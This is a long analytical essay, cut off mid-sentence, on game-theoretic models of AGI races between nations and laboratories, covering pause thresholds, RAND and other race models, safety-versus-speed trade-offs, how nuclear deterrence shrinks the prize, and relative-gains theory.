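The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that AGI can't be like nuclear weapons because a country can own a bomb without using it, whereas making AGI and "firing" it are the same action. Ash thought that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well over 50 percent. In this model, the threshold is that high only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. For someone who thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad as victory is good, a 1 percent chance of doom is enough to justify restraint.

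If nuclear deterrence survives, $W$ should be smaller. Suppose it falls from 1 to 0.25, a figure invented for illustration, while $D$ stays at −9. The threshold is then $0.25/9.25$, or about 2.7 percent. A government that put $q$ at 7 percent, within the range of AI researchers' median estimates, would take advantage of a rival's pause if $W$ were 1, but would pause as well if $W$ were 0.25.

### How much trust each side needs

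The threshold doesn't depend on $L$, the harm from coming second. A country that knows its rival will pause isn't in danger of coming second, so even a very large $L$ can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But $L$ matters if the country has any doubt that its rival will pause.

Let $t$ be the probability that the rival will pause. If the rival does pause, the country gains $q|D|-(1-q)W$ by pausing rather than building. If the rival builds, the country loses by having paused, and the bottom right cell of the table minus the one above it gives the size of the loss:

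$$(1-q)\frac{W+L}{2}+qD-\big[(1-q)L+qD\big]=(1-q)\frac{W-L}{2}$$

$D$ has dropped out, because the country faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it joins in. By pausing, it gives up an even chance at the prize, $W-L$. So it should pause if

$$t\,\big[q|D|-(1-q)W\big] > (1-t)(1-q)\frac{W-L}{2}$$

A larger gap between winning and losing makes the right side larger, and the country then needs more trust. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, so $L=-W$, and the condition simplifies to

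$$t > \frac{(1-q)W}{q|D|}$$

At a 20 percent risk of misalignment, with $W=1$ and $L=-1$, this is $0.8/1.8$, or about 44 percent. With $W=0.25$ and $L=-0.25$, it is $0.2/1.8$, or about 11 percent. If the stakes of coming first were that small, a government could reasonably pause even if it thought its rival would probably build.

The model also assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or block any later one, so that only the winner's alignment matters. That is hard to reconcile with nuclear deterrence surviving, because the leader then can't safely stop its rival from finishing. If both countries complete their systems, either system could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each has an independent 20 percent chance of being misaligned. The risk is then 20 percent if only the rival builds and 36 percent if both do. With $W=0.25$ and $L=-0.25$, a country that also builds can expect $0.36\times(-9)=-3.24$,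 while one that pauses can expect $-0.2-1.8=-2$, so it should pause even if it is certain that its rival won't.

This example exaggerates the effect. Two developers using similar methods would probably succeed or fail together, and a country that paused would probably still build AGI later, with some risk of its own. But the post's author accepts, in a reply to a comment, that restraint can be the only equilibrium if the loser's AI is dangerous too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar range of results for two competing companies. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between.

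### RAND's model of a faster or slower race

Governments may be less interested in whether to build AGI than in how fast to build it. In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI first. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which gives less priority to reducing risk. The first country gets $A$ and the second gets $B$, which includes its gains from adopting the other's AGI. If either accelerates, both lose $c$ because of the added danger. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is $x$, which is less than half.

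Suppose the rival chooses the baseline pace. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from $0.5$ to $1-x$, and it pays $c$. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

If the left side is smaller than $c$, the game is a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. This condition resembles the earlier test of whether racing is worthwhile, since $0.5-x$ is the improvement in a country's chances and $A-B$ is the prize.

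Take $A=10$, $B=4$ and $x=0.3$. Accelerating is worth $0.2\times 6=1.2$, so if $c=1$ both countries accelerate. If surviving deterrence raises $B$, the second country's payoff, to 8, accelerating is worth $0.2\times 2=0.4$, and both can safely choose the baseline pace even though AGI is as dangerous as before.

AGI will probably take more than one round of investment, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries play repeatedly. In each round there is a probability $p$ that AGI does not arrive, and both countries then earn something from the AI they have. Call this income $R_b$ when both keep to the baseline pace, $R_a$ when both accelerate, and $R_s$ for a country that accelerates alone. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable when

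$$c > (0.5-x)(A-B)+\frac{p}{1-p}(R_s-R_b)$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the expected number of rounds before the one in which AGI arrives, which is nine when $p$ is 0.9. If a lone accelerator earns just 0.1 more per round, its expected extra profit over those rounds is 0.9, and $c$ has to exceed 2.1 when $B=4$, or 1.3 when $B=8$. The profits from selling better AI along the way can therefore break an agreement that would have survived if the prize were the only temptation. A working nuclear deterrent does not reduce those profits.

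Repetition also lets the countries punish each other. They could both keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Restraint then holds if

$$c+\frac{p}{1-p}(R_b-R_a) > (1-p)(0.5-x)(A-B)+p(R_s-R_a)$$

The left side contains the danger avoided and the income that both countries would lose in an all-out race. The right side is what a country can gain by cheating once. Suppose $R_b$ is 0.1 more than $R_a$, and $R_s$ is 0.2 more. With $p=0.9$ and $B=4$, the left side is $c+0.9$ and the right side is 0.3, so restraint holds however small $c$ is.

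That result depends on AGI being far off. If $p$ falls to 0.2, $c$ has to exceed about 0.98, nearly as much as in a single round with no interim income, because too little future is left for the punishment to matter. A smaller prize helps most at this stage. With $B=8$, a $c$ of 0.34 is enough. The punishment also depends on both countries earning more by going slowly than by racing each other. That could be true, since racing is expensive, but AI companies would probably disagree.

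Neither country can punish cheating it doesn't notice. Abraham and colleagues think cooperation needs reliable ways to check what the other side is doing, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that each country must gain at least as much from cooperating as it loses from the monitoring.

### Sabotage and the suicide region

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic for most of its length. It starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give the most economic growth, but each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes cumulative risks,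 such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

Wonder weapons and preemptive strikes are much less tempting if nuclear deterrence survives. But the original result, mutual sabotage, doesn't depend on either, and a cyberattack on a data centre is usually too small for a nuclear threat to deter. The two RAND papers also disagree about repetition. Abraham and colleagues conclude that it can support cooperation, while Root concludes that it makes matters worse.

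The bleakest result comes from the finance scholar David Tan. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether countries race. Let $V$ be the value of AGI, $I$ the cost of deploying it, and $S$ the share of its value that goes to the follower. In the notation used above, the payoffs are

$$\text{Leader: } (1-S)(1-q)V-q|D|-I$$

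$$\text{Follower: } S(1-q)V-q|D|$$

The term for catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)(1-q)}$$

But deployment is worth its risks only if the leader's own payoff is above zero, which requires

$$V > \frac{I+q|D|}{(1-S)(1-q)}$$

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A country in that range expects to lose by deploying AGI, but deploys it anyway because it expects to lose even more if its rival deploys first. With $I=1$, $q=0.2$, $|D|=50$ and $S=0$, the region runs from 1.25 to 13.75. A worse catastrophe raises only the upper limit, so the region gets wider.

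This result depends on a winner-takes-all payoff. Tan sets $S$ near zero because he expects the leader to dominate the follower completely. He contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff because in the AGI race "there is no credible threat of a second strike". If nuclear deterrence survives, that threat remains, so the follower keeps its territory and government and can go on to build its own AGI. At $S=0.5$ a country gains nothing by leading, so the region disappears.

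However, a moderately larger share for the follower isn't enough. With the same numbers and $S=0.4$, countries would still deploy at an expected loss when $V$ is between 6.25 and about 23. This range disappears only when the follower's share reaches about 48 percent. Nuclear weapons can protect a country's cities, but they can't guarantee it nearly half the economic value of AGI. Tan suggests a treaty under which the winner shares its gains.

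Another assumption in the model is at least as important: if one country waits, the other deploys. This matches the column of the post's table in which the rival builds, where the catastrophe also cancelled out. So the models lead to the same choice when a rival is certain to go ahead, unless a second system would add to the danger. They differ on whether the two countries can still stop together. Tan says that his model describes a race already under way, with the opponent's acceleration as the default. Officials in Washington and Beijing may see things that way, but the model assumes it and so can't be evidence that they are right.

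### Civilian benefits and unequal rivals

Nuclear deterrence limits what a winner can gain by force, but the winner would still get new medicines and faster growth. These might be valuable enough to keep $W$ close to 1, which would keep the threshold close to 10 percent.

But the country that comes second would get many of the same benefits, so $L$ would rise too. Suppose $W=1$ and $L=0.5$. At a 20 percent risk, a country gains 1 by pausing if its rival also pauses, and loses $0.8\times 0.25=0.2$ if the rival builds. It should pause if it thinks the chance of its rival pausing is above $0.2/1.2$, or about 17 percent. That is much closer to 11 percent than to 44. Large civilian benefits therefore raise the level of danger at which restraint becomes worthwhile, but above that level the countries don't need to trust each other much, provided the benefits spread.

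If the danger is small, the two countries may not want restraint. With the same payoffs, each prefers a world where both build to one where both pause whenever $q$ is below about 7.7 percent, so there is no bargain to make.

The model also gives a mutual pause a value of 0, as if it meant giving up the benefits of AGI for good. If a pause only delays AGI by five years, a country that builds now gets those benefits five years sooner, plus whatever it gains from being first. Together, these gains might be worth far less than 1. Some leaders may still care a great deal about the delay. A commenter on the post points out that fast progress could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less forever.

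So far the countries have had equal chances, but one may be well ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard. Racing brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the winner's advantage ranges from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Suppose the advantage is 1, technological uncertainty is set low, and the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both behave alike. By the paper's formulas, the frontrunner would pause even against a racing rival if catastrophe were at least about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard would join the pause only if it were at least about 3.6 times as bad. Between those values, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

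If the winner's advantage is only 0.25, the laggard joins the pause when catastrophe is about 0.14 times as bad as a safe win is good. A smaller prize therefore changes the laggard's behaviour more than the leader's, and the laggard is the country a cautious leader worries about.

### When the two sides see different games

An agreement has to make sense to both governments, even if they disagree about $q$. Suppose Washington puts it at 5 percent and Beijing at 20. With $W=1$, $L=-1$ and $D=-9$, Washington's estimate is below the 10 percent threshold, so it would build even if it were sure that Beijing would pause. Beijing can work this out, so it builds too. With $W=0.25$ and $L=-0.25$, the threshold falls below both estimates and an agreement can hold. Even then, Washington has to believe Beijing is at least 53 percent likely to pause, while Beijing needs only 11 percent confidence that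 Washington will.

Real estimates differ by much more. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk would be too low to justify restraint with either set of payoffs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed as its main case. Governments may also disagree about what they are competing for. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how some people see a winner-takes-all contest for superintelligence, while others see an ordinary technology race that needs no special coordination.

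A more awkward disagreement arises if each side thinks its own engineers are more careful. The catastrophe terms in Tan's model then no longer cancel, and leading becomes more attractive by

$$|D|\,(q_{\text{rival}}-q_{\text{self}})$$

Tan calls this the "saviour premium". With $|D|=50$ and a difference of ten percentage points, it is 5, five times the cost of deployment in the earlier example. Amodei makes this kind of argument when he fears that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are working to prevent. Nuclear deterrence doesn't weaken the argument, because the argument concerns accidents. Each side can believe that the other's project is riskier, although they can't both be right. Shared evidence about each other's safety work would probably reduce this motive more than any change in the military balance.

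Finally, the governments may doubt that deterrence will survive. Suppose one thinks there is a one in five chance that AI will defeat its deterrent. If the stakes, $W$, are 1 in that case and 0.25 otherwise, they average 0.4. The threshold rises from 2.7 to 4.3 percent, and at a 20 percent risk of misalignment the government needs about 18 percent confidence in its rival, up from 11 percent. If officials reason this way, moderate doubt about deterrence shouldn't ruin an agreement.

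Governments may not prefer restraint even if nuclear deterrence survives. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that they may give far more weight to falling behind than to catastrophe, because they treat the loss of sovereignty as certain and immediate but catastrophe as something that might happen later. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma because states care more about their capability relative to a rival's than about safety. A government with those priorities is worse off whenever it pauses and its rival doesn't, even if nobody could invade it.

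Each government also has to consider what the other believes. If Washington trusts its own submarines but thinks Beijing fears for its missiles, it will expect Beijing to build AGI and may decide to build it as well. Rendall and colleagues' judgement that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence gives Washington some reason to put $t$ fairly high. It also gives Washington a selfish reason to avoid anything that looks like a plan to disarm China, since a frightened rival is less likely to pause.

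## How the size of the prize affects speed and safety

Countries that decide against a pause still have to choose how fast to go and how much safety work to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model of this choice that much later work builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability $c$, which reflects its talent and resources, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c-s$ wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

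A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At $e=1$ a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and at $e=0$ the team doesn't care who wins. Enmity is therefore the prize for being first, as a fraction of the difference in value between winning safely and a disaster.

### How much safety a leader can afford

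Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can still win by cutting its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is $(1-e)s$. So it won't cut corners to win as long as

$$(1-e)s \ge s-\Delta, \quad\text{or}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

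The leader wants as much safety as it can get without losing, so it chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or full safety if $\Delta$ is at least $e$. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses 20 percent safety if enmity is 1, 40 percent if it is 0.5 and 80 percent if it is 0.25.

The payoffs used earlier for two countries deciding whether to pause can illustrate how nuclear deterrence might affect safety. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, enmity is $2/10$, or 0.2. If deterrence changes the payoffs for winning and losing to 0.25 and −0.25, enmity is $0.5/9.25$, or about 0.054. A leader only 0.05 ahead would then raise its safety level from 25 percent to about 93 percent.

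This large improvement comes from a change unrelated to safety research. Like the earlier model of building or pausing, the result depends on the generous assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

Companies could shrink the prize by signing contracts to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to this model. If the winner gives away half, to causes that the teams like only a little less than keeping the money (in the model's terms, the donation is 20 percent as bad as a disaster), effective enmity is multiplied by $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56. A leader that would have chosen 40 percent safety then chooses 72 percent. However, the winner might break its promise.

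### What competitors know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they don't know any team's capability, even their own. The table uses their formulas to show the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible team capabilities, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams and enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
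|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| Five teams, 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, 0.25 | 20% | 58% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, except where the risk is already zero. Adding teams raises the risk here, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

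Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study states in a similar situation. They find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. In other races, states are safer when they know everyone's capabilities than when they know only their own, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less.

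In these models, each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh let two companies change speed at any time, and find that secrecy can lead them to race. The companies can stay within the pace that safety research can handle, or race ahead and risk a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If each sees the other's AI models only when they go on sale, a company that secretly speeds up gets a head start before its rival can react. When the danger of disaster is low, they race however short this delay is. When it is high enough, they can keep to the safe pace however long the delay is. In between, they can keep to it only if the delay is short.

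As a rough estimate, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long. This uses the growth and discount rates from one of the paper's examples and assumes a constant hazard whenever the leading company is beyond what is safe. AGI will probably take years of moves and countermoves, so a model in which companies respond to each other seems more realistic than one in which they make a single choice without knowing what their rivals have built. That knowledge may tempt a company to cut corners, but it also allows companies to enforce a deal.

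### When a smaller prize does not help

In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that lowering enmity between two states never raises the risk of disaster but may not reduce it. In their model, the states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. Each can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that masters the technology can deploy it without risking disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing $-e$ and a disaster −1, where $e$ is the level of enmity.

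Suppose two equally advanced states both plan to wait until the technology is safe. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects $-e/2$. One of them considers deploying the weaker version now, just once. Let $a$ be the chance that this ends the race, in victory or disaster, and $d$ the chance of disaster. Its expected payoff is $-d-(1-a)e/2$, which is better than waiting if

$$a\,e > 2d$$

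With $a=0.14$ and $d=0.01$, both states deploy early if enmity is above a threshold of about 0.14. If the most powerful version is risky enough that neither uses it, and each state has a 1 percent chance per period of mastering the technology, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 7 percent. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.2 cuts the prize by four-fifths but leaves this chance unchanged, while lowering enmity below the threshold eliminates the risk.

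The prize also affects how a state behaves when it is behind. At high enmity, a trailing state with a usable weak version deploys it before understanding it, because otherwise it will probably lose, while at moderate enmity it waits to catch up. A smaller prize can therefore make the trailing state more patient, but it can also make safety research backfire. In one example with enmity 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster, and they hold back if the risk is above about 20 percent. Safety research that lowers the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make the race as a whole more dangerous. At high enmity, the states are more likely to be using the powerful version already, so making it safer is more likely to help.

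Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, describe a race in which the size of the prize makes no difference at all. Their players tend to copy whoever is doing well. Unsafe developers move $v$ times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability $p$. Let $R$ be the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs to finish, and suppose it is so large that other earnings hardly matter. Two safe developers get $R/2$ each per round, and two unsafe ones get $(1-p)vR/2$ each. If an unsafe developer meets a safe one, it gets $(1-p)vR$ and the safe one gets nothing. Everyone is better off in a safe population if

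$$p > 1-\frac{1}{v}$$

But safe behaviour spreads only if it pays better against an even mix of opponents, which requires $R/2 > (1-p)\,3vR/2$, or

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{3v}$$

$R$ cancels out of both conditions. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between those thresholds, everyone would prefer a safe race, but unsafe development takes over. In one of the paper's examples, the prize is worth 100 a round and ordinary earnings are 4, so halving the prize would change very little.

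The size of the prize cancels out because an unsafe developer is assumed to lose only its own winnings in a disaster, so a smaller prize reduces what it can lose as much as what it can gain. This may be true of a start-up with only its future profits at stake, but not of a government worried about a pandemic or a loss of control, because a smaller prize wouldn't reduce the number of people killed.

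Fudenberg and Koh's model similarly assumes that a disaster costs companies only profits, which leads to an odd result. Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, its rival's progress lowers them at rate $\beta$, and safety research advances at a fraction $g$ of top speed. If the hazard is constant, the two companies can keep to the safe pace only if it is at least $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. With $\alpha=2$ and $g=0.5$, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the minimum hazard from 0.5 to 0.75. Companies that harm each other less therefore need a greater danger to restrain them, because racing together is more profitable for both. A smaller $\alpha$, meaning less profit from a company's own progress, does favour restraint.

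### How people and language models play

Real decision-makers may not respond to incentives as sharply as these formulas suggest. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a race based on Han's model and compared them with 340 people from an earlier experiment. In each round, players chose between a safe step and an unsafe one, which was 1.5 times as long and paid more immediately. The race ended at an unpredictable time, and whoever was ahead won 100 but could then lose everything. The chance of losing everything grew with the winner's share of unsafe steps, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

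Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe step 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Choices also varied more between people than between repeated runs of any one model. An evolutionary model predicted that unsafe play would fall from 98 percent at the middle risk level to 2 percent at the highest, but the earlier experiment found no clear difference between people at those two levels. People's later choices were more closely related to what the opponent had just done and who was ahead.

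The prize was always 100, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a smaller one would have made anyone more careful. It's also unclear how well language models understand such a game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. A government that asked an AI adviser how fast to race might get a confident answer based on miscalculated payoffs.

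### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure the effect of the prize in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper, three laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Their computing power doubles every six months. Each laboratory uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, chooses how much to use for making its models more capable, and serves customers with the rest.

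At each moment, the rate at which a catastrophe may occur is

$$\lambda = \big[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\big]\,e^{-S}$$

$F$ is how capable the AI is, and $\dot F$ is how fast it is improving. $h$ is the danger of having a model that capable, $k$ is the danger of training a stronger one, and $S$ is what safety researchers have learned. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Slower development allows more of this learning but also means more months with dangerous models. In the main case, the learning matters more. If $H$ is the total hazard over the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$.

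At the end, one laboratory wins a commercial prize. Arriving early raises a laboratory's chance of winning, to 55 percent if it is one year ahead of two rivals who are tied. Each laboratory also has a value $B$, which it loses only in a catastrophe. In the main case, the prize is $3B$.

Now suppose one of $N$ laboratories considers arriving a month later. Let $V$ be the amount by which total hazard would fall if they all did so. Its own delay lowers the hazard by only $V/N$. It loses $r$ because it values money sooner, and it also loses $\kappa\pi(N-1)/N$ because its chance of winning falls. Here $\kappa$ measures how much a head start matters, and $\pi$ is the prize as a share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. Multiplying by $N$, it accepts the delay if

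$$V \ge Nr+\kappa\pi(N-1)$$

With three laboratories, $r=0.25$ percent a month, $\kappa=0.075$ and $\pi=0.5$, the right side is $0.75+7.5$, or about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule delays everyone, no laboratory's odds change and the laboratories together take the whole hazard into account, so a delay is worthwhile whenever $V$ is at least $r$, or 0.25 percent. Racing laboratories therefore reject many delays that would benefit all of them.

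| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, prize of $9B$ | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Race, prize of $3B$ (main case) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, prize of $B$ | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| Race, each counts all of its own hazard | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

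In the main case, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of this reduction attributed to the contest for the prize depends on whether the contest is removed before or after each laboratory takes account of all the hazard it creates. If the contest is removed first, so that speed no longer affects who wins, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction. If laboratories first take account of all their hazard, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then contributes only 39 percent of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of its own hazard needs only a third as much reward to take the same risk.

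These numbers describe a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the size of the prize, the growth in computing power and how danger rises with capability. He also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability, and sets $\kappa$ to the value that makes them choose to spend that much. Impatience and ignored hazard alone can't explain so much speed, so the contest has to explain the rest. The large share he attributes to the contest is therefore partly a result of the method, as he more or less acknowledges.

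The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when removed first and 20 percent when removed second, an average of 44 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the laboratories would spend more than half their computing power on capability even with no prize for speed. The median estimates from the survey of AI researchers, 5 to 10 percent, are below that level, though they aren't estimates for a full-speed takeoff, which Gan reasonably expects to be more dangerous. But someone who thinks even a rushed takeoff has only a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe shouldn't expect a smaller prize to slow the race much.

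The common rule in the table is also extreme, since it stops nearly all work on capability for years. If the rule can delay the arrival of AGI by at most 12 months, the lowest chance of catastrophe it can achieve is 47 percent. The laboratories would reach about the same chance without any rule if the prize fell from $3B$ to $B$.

### Open publication, one-sided restraint and the White House Accord

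In this model, open publication would slow the race as much as a common rule, provided every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. All the laboratories would then be working on the same frontier, so none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research because that research would move everyone forward. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, which restores some of the advantage of speed. Publication also reaches foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out of the model.

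Restraint by one laboratory reduces the risk much less than a common rule that binds all three. If one laboratory slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, a reduction about 27 percent as large as the common rule would achieve.

A smaller prize can even make rivals speed up when one laboratory slows down a little. The slowdown improves the others' chances of winning, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe but also makes a further head start more valuable to them. In a level race among $N$ laboratories, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than $N(N-2)$ times $B$. With three laboratories this threshold is $3B$, exactly the prize in the main case, so with a smaller prize they would speed up slightly.

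In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speed as before, but that it could still make the race safer. If every laboratory raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The laboratories would also stop serving customers and put the other 75 percent of their computing power into capability. With the same share of computing power for safety, a common rule on speed would cut the risk to 4.1 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

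### From companies to countries

Gan's prize is commercial, and nothing in his calibration comes from relations between states, but his distinction between the prize and $B$ is still useful for thinking about countries. $B$ is what a country keeps whether it comes first or second, as long as there is no catastrophe. If nuclear deterrence survives, that includes its territory, its government and the lives of its people. Deterrence therefore moves much of what a country has at stake out of the prize and into $B$, though it doesn't make AGI less valuable.

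With two racers and a prize of $3B$, the model gives a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. The same formula gives roughly 35 percent for a prize of $B$ and about 13 percent for a tenth of $B$. The direction of this effect is more trustworthy than its size, since nobody has measured how much a month's head start is worth in geopolitics. Restraint may also work better between two countries than among three companies. With two racers, $N(N-2)$ is zero, so in a level race the rival responds to a small slowdown by slowing a little itself, however small the prize is.

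Like other racers, a government that counts only harm to its own citizens will take risks that it wouldn't take if it also counted deaths abroad, and deterrence doesn't change that. Deterrence also doesn't stop companies within each country from racing each other. Gan's three laboratories reach a 75 percent chance of catastrophe without any foreign rival, so two governments that no longer wanted to race each other would still have to restrain their own companies.

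Other results depend on having many competitors. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, find that unsafe development becomes less common when a few developers compete with far more rivals than the rest do, which reduces the need for regulation. This might help in an industry of hundreds of companies, but it is of little use in a race between two or three nuclear powers.

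Full publication between Washington and Beijing is hard to imagine, but they might agree to a narrower exchange. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes enforce itself. But when technological leadership is very valuable, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two countries falls within a certain range. A smaller prize should make that condition less of an obstacle.

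Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, hidden capabilities are a bigger problem for governments than for companies. A company has to release a model eventually to earn money from it, while a government could keep one secret for years and use it for intelligence work or to design the next model. A rival that found out late would still have its nuclear deterrent, but it might have missed its chance to respond while the lead was small.

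## Whether nuclear-armed rivals need to fear each other's gains

A government may mind coming second in AI even if its own people are better off. If AGI made Americans twice as rich and the Chinese three times as rich, some American officials would treat that as a defeat. Scholars of international relations distinguish absolute gains, which are a state's gains in its own terms, from relative gains, which are its gains compared with a rival's. If nuclear-armed rivals have to worry about relative gains, the benefit of reaching AGI first could remain large even though the winner can't conquer anyone.

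### Why a state might refuse a profitable deal

Kenneth Waltz, who founded structural realism, made the basic argument for fearing a rival's gains in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from one another, so a state that feels insecure has to ask who will gain more from a deal, not only whether both will gain. Its partner might spend the extra wealth on weapons.

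Joseph Grieco developed this argument in 1988, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, against scholars who thought international institutions could get rivals to cooperate. He described a state's satisfaction with a deal as

$$U = V - k(W - V)$$

where $V$ is its own gain, $W$ is its partner's, and $k$ is how much it minds the gap. Suppose a joint AI arrangement, such as a shared research programme, would give country A 6 and country B 4. Without it, each would get 3. B's satisfaction with the deal is $4-2k$, so B refuses if $k$ is more than 0.5, even though it would be giving up a real gain.

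Grieco expected $k$ to be higher if the partner is an old adversary, if the state's relative power has been declining, or if the partner can easily turn its gains into power elsewhere. By these standards, $k$ should be high for AI deals between the United States and China.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that it is more useful to ask when relative gains matter than whether they do. They cite Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains rarely prevent cooperation if the absolute gains are large or if more than two states are involved. When there are many states, a state that refuses a deal with a rival may fall behind those that accept. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, adds that refusing to trade can make a rival more hostile.

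Snidal's point about numbers is less reassuring for AI, where the United States and China are far ahead of other countries. But he also found that relative gains matter much less if the two states weren't in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. The earlier model of whether to pause or build superintelligence gives a similar result. With payoffs of 0.25 for winning, −0.25 for losing and −9 for catastrophe, mutual restraint was stable if the risk of misalignment was above 2.7 percent. If a government minds the gap as much as it values its own gains ($k=1$), winning alone is worth 0.75 to it, and the threshold rises to

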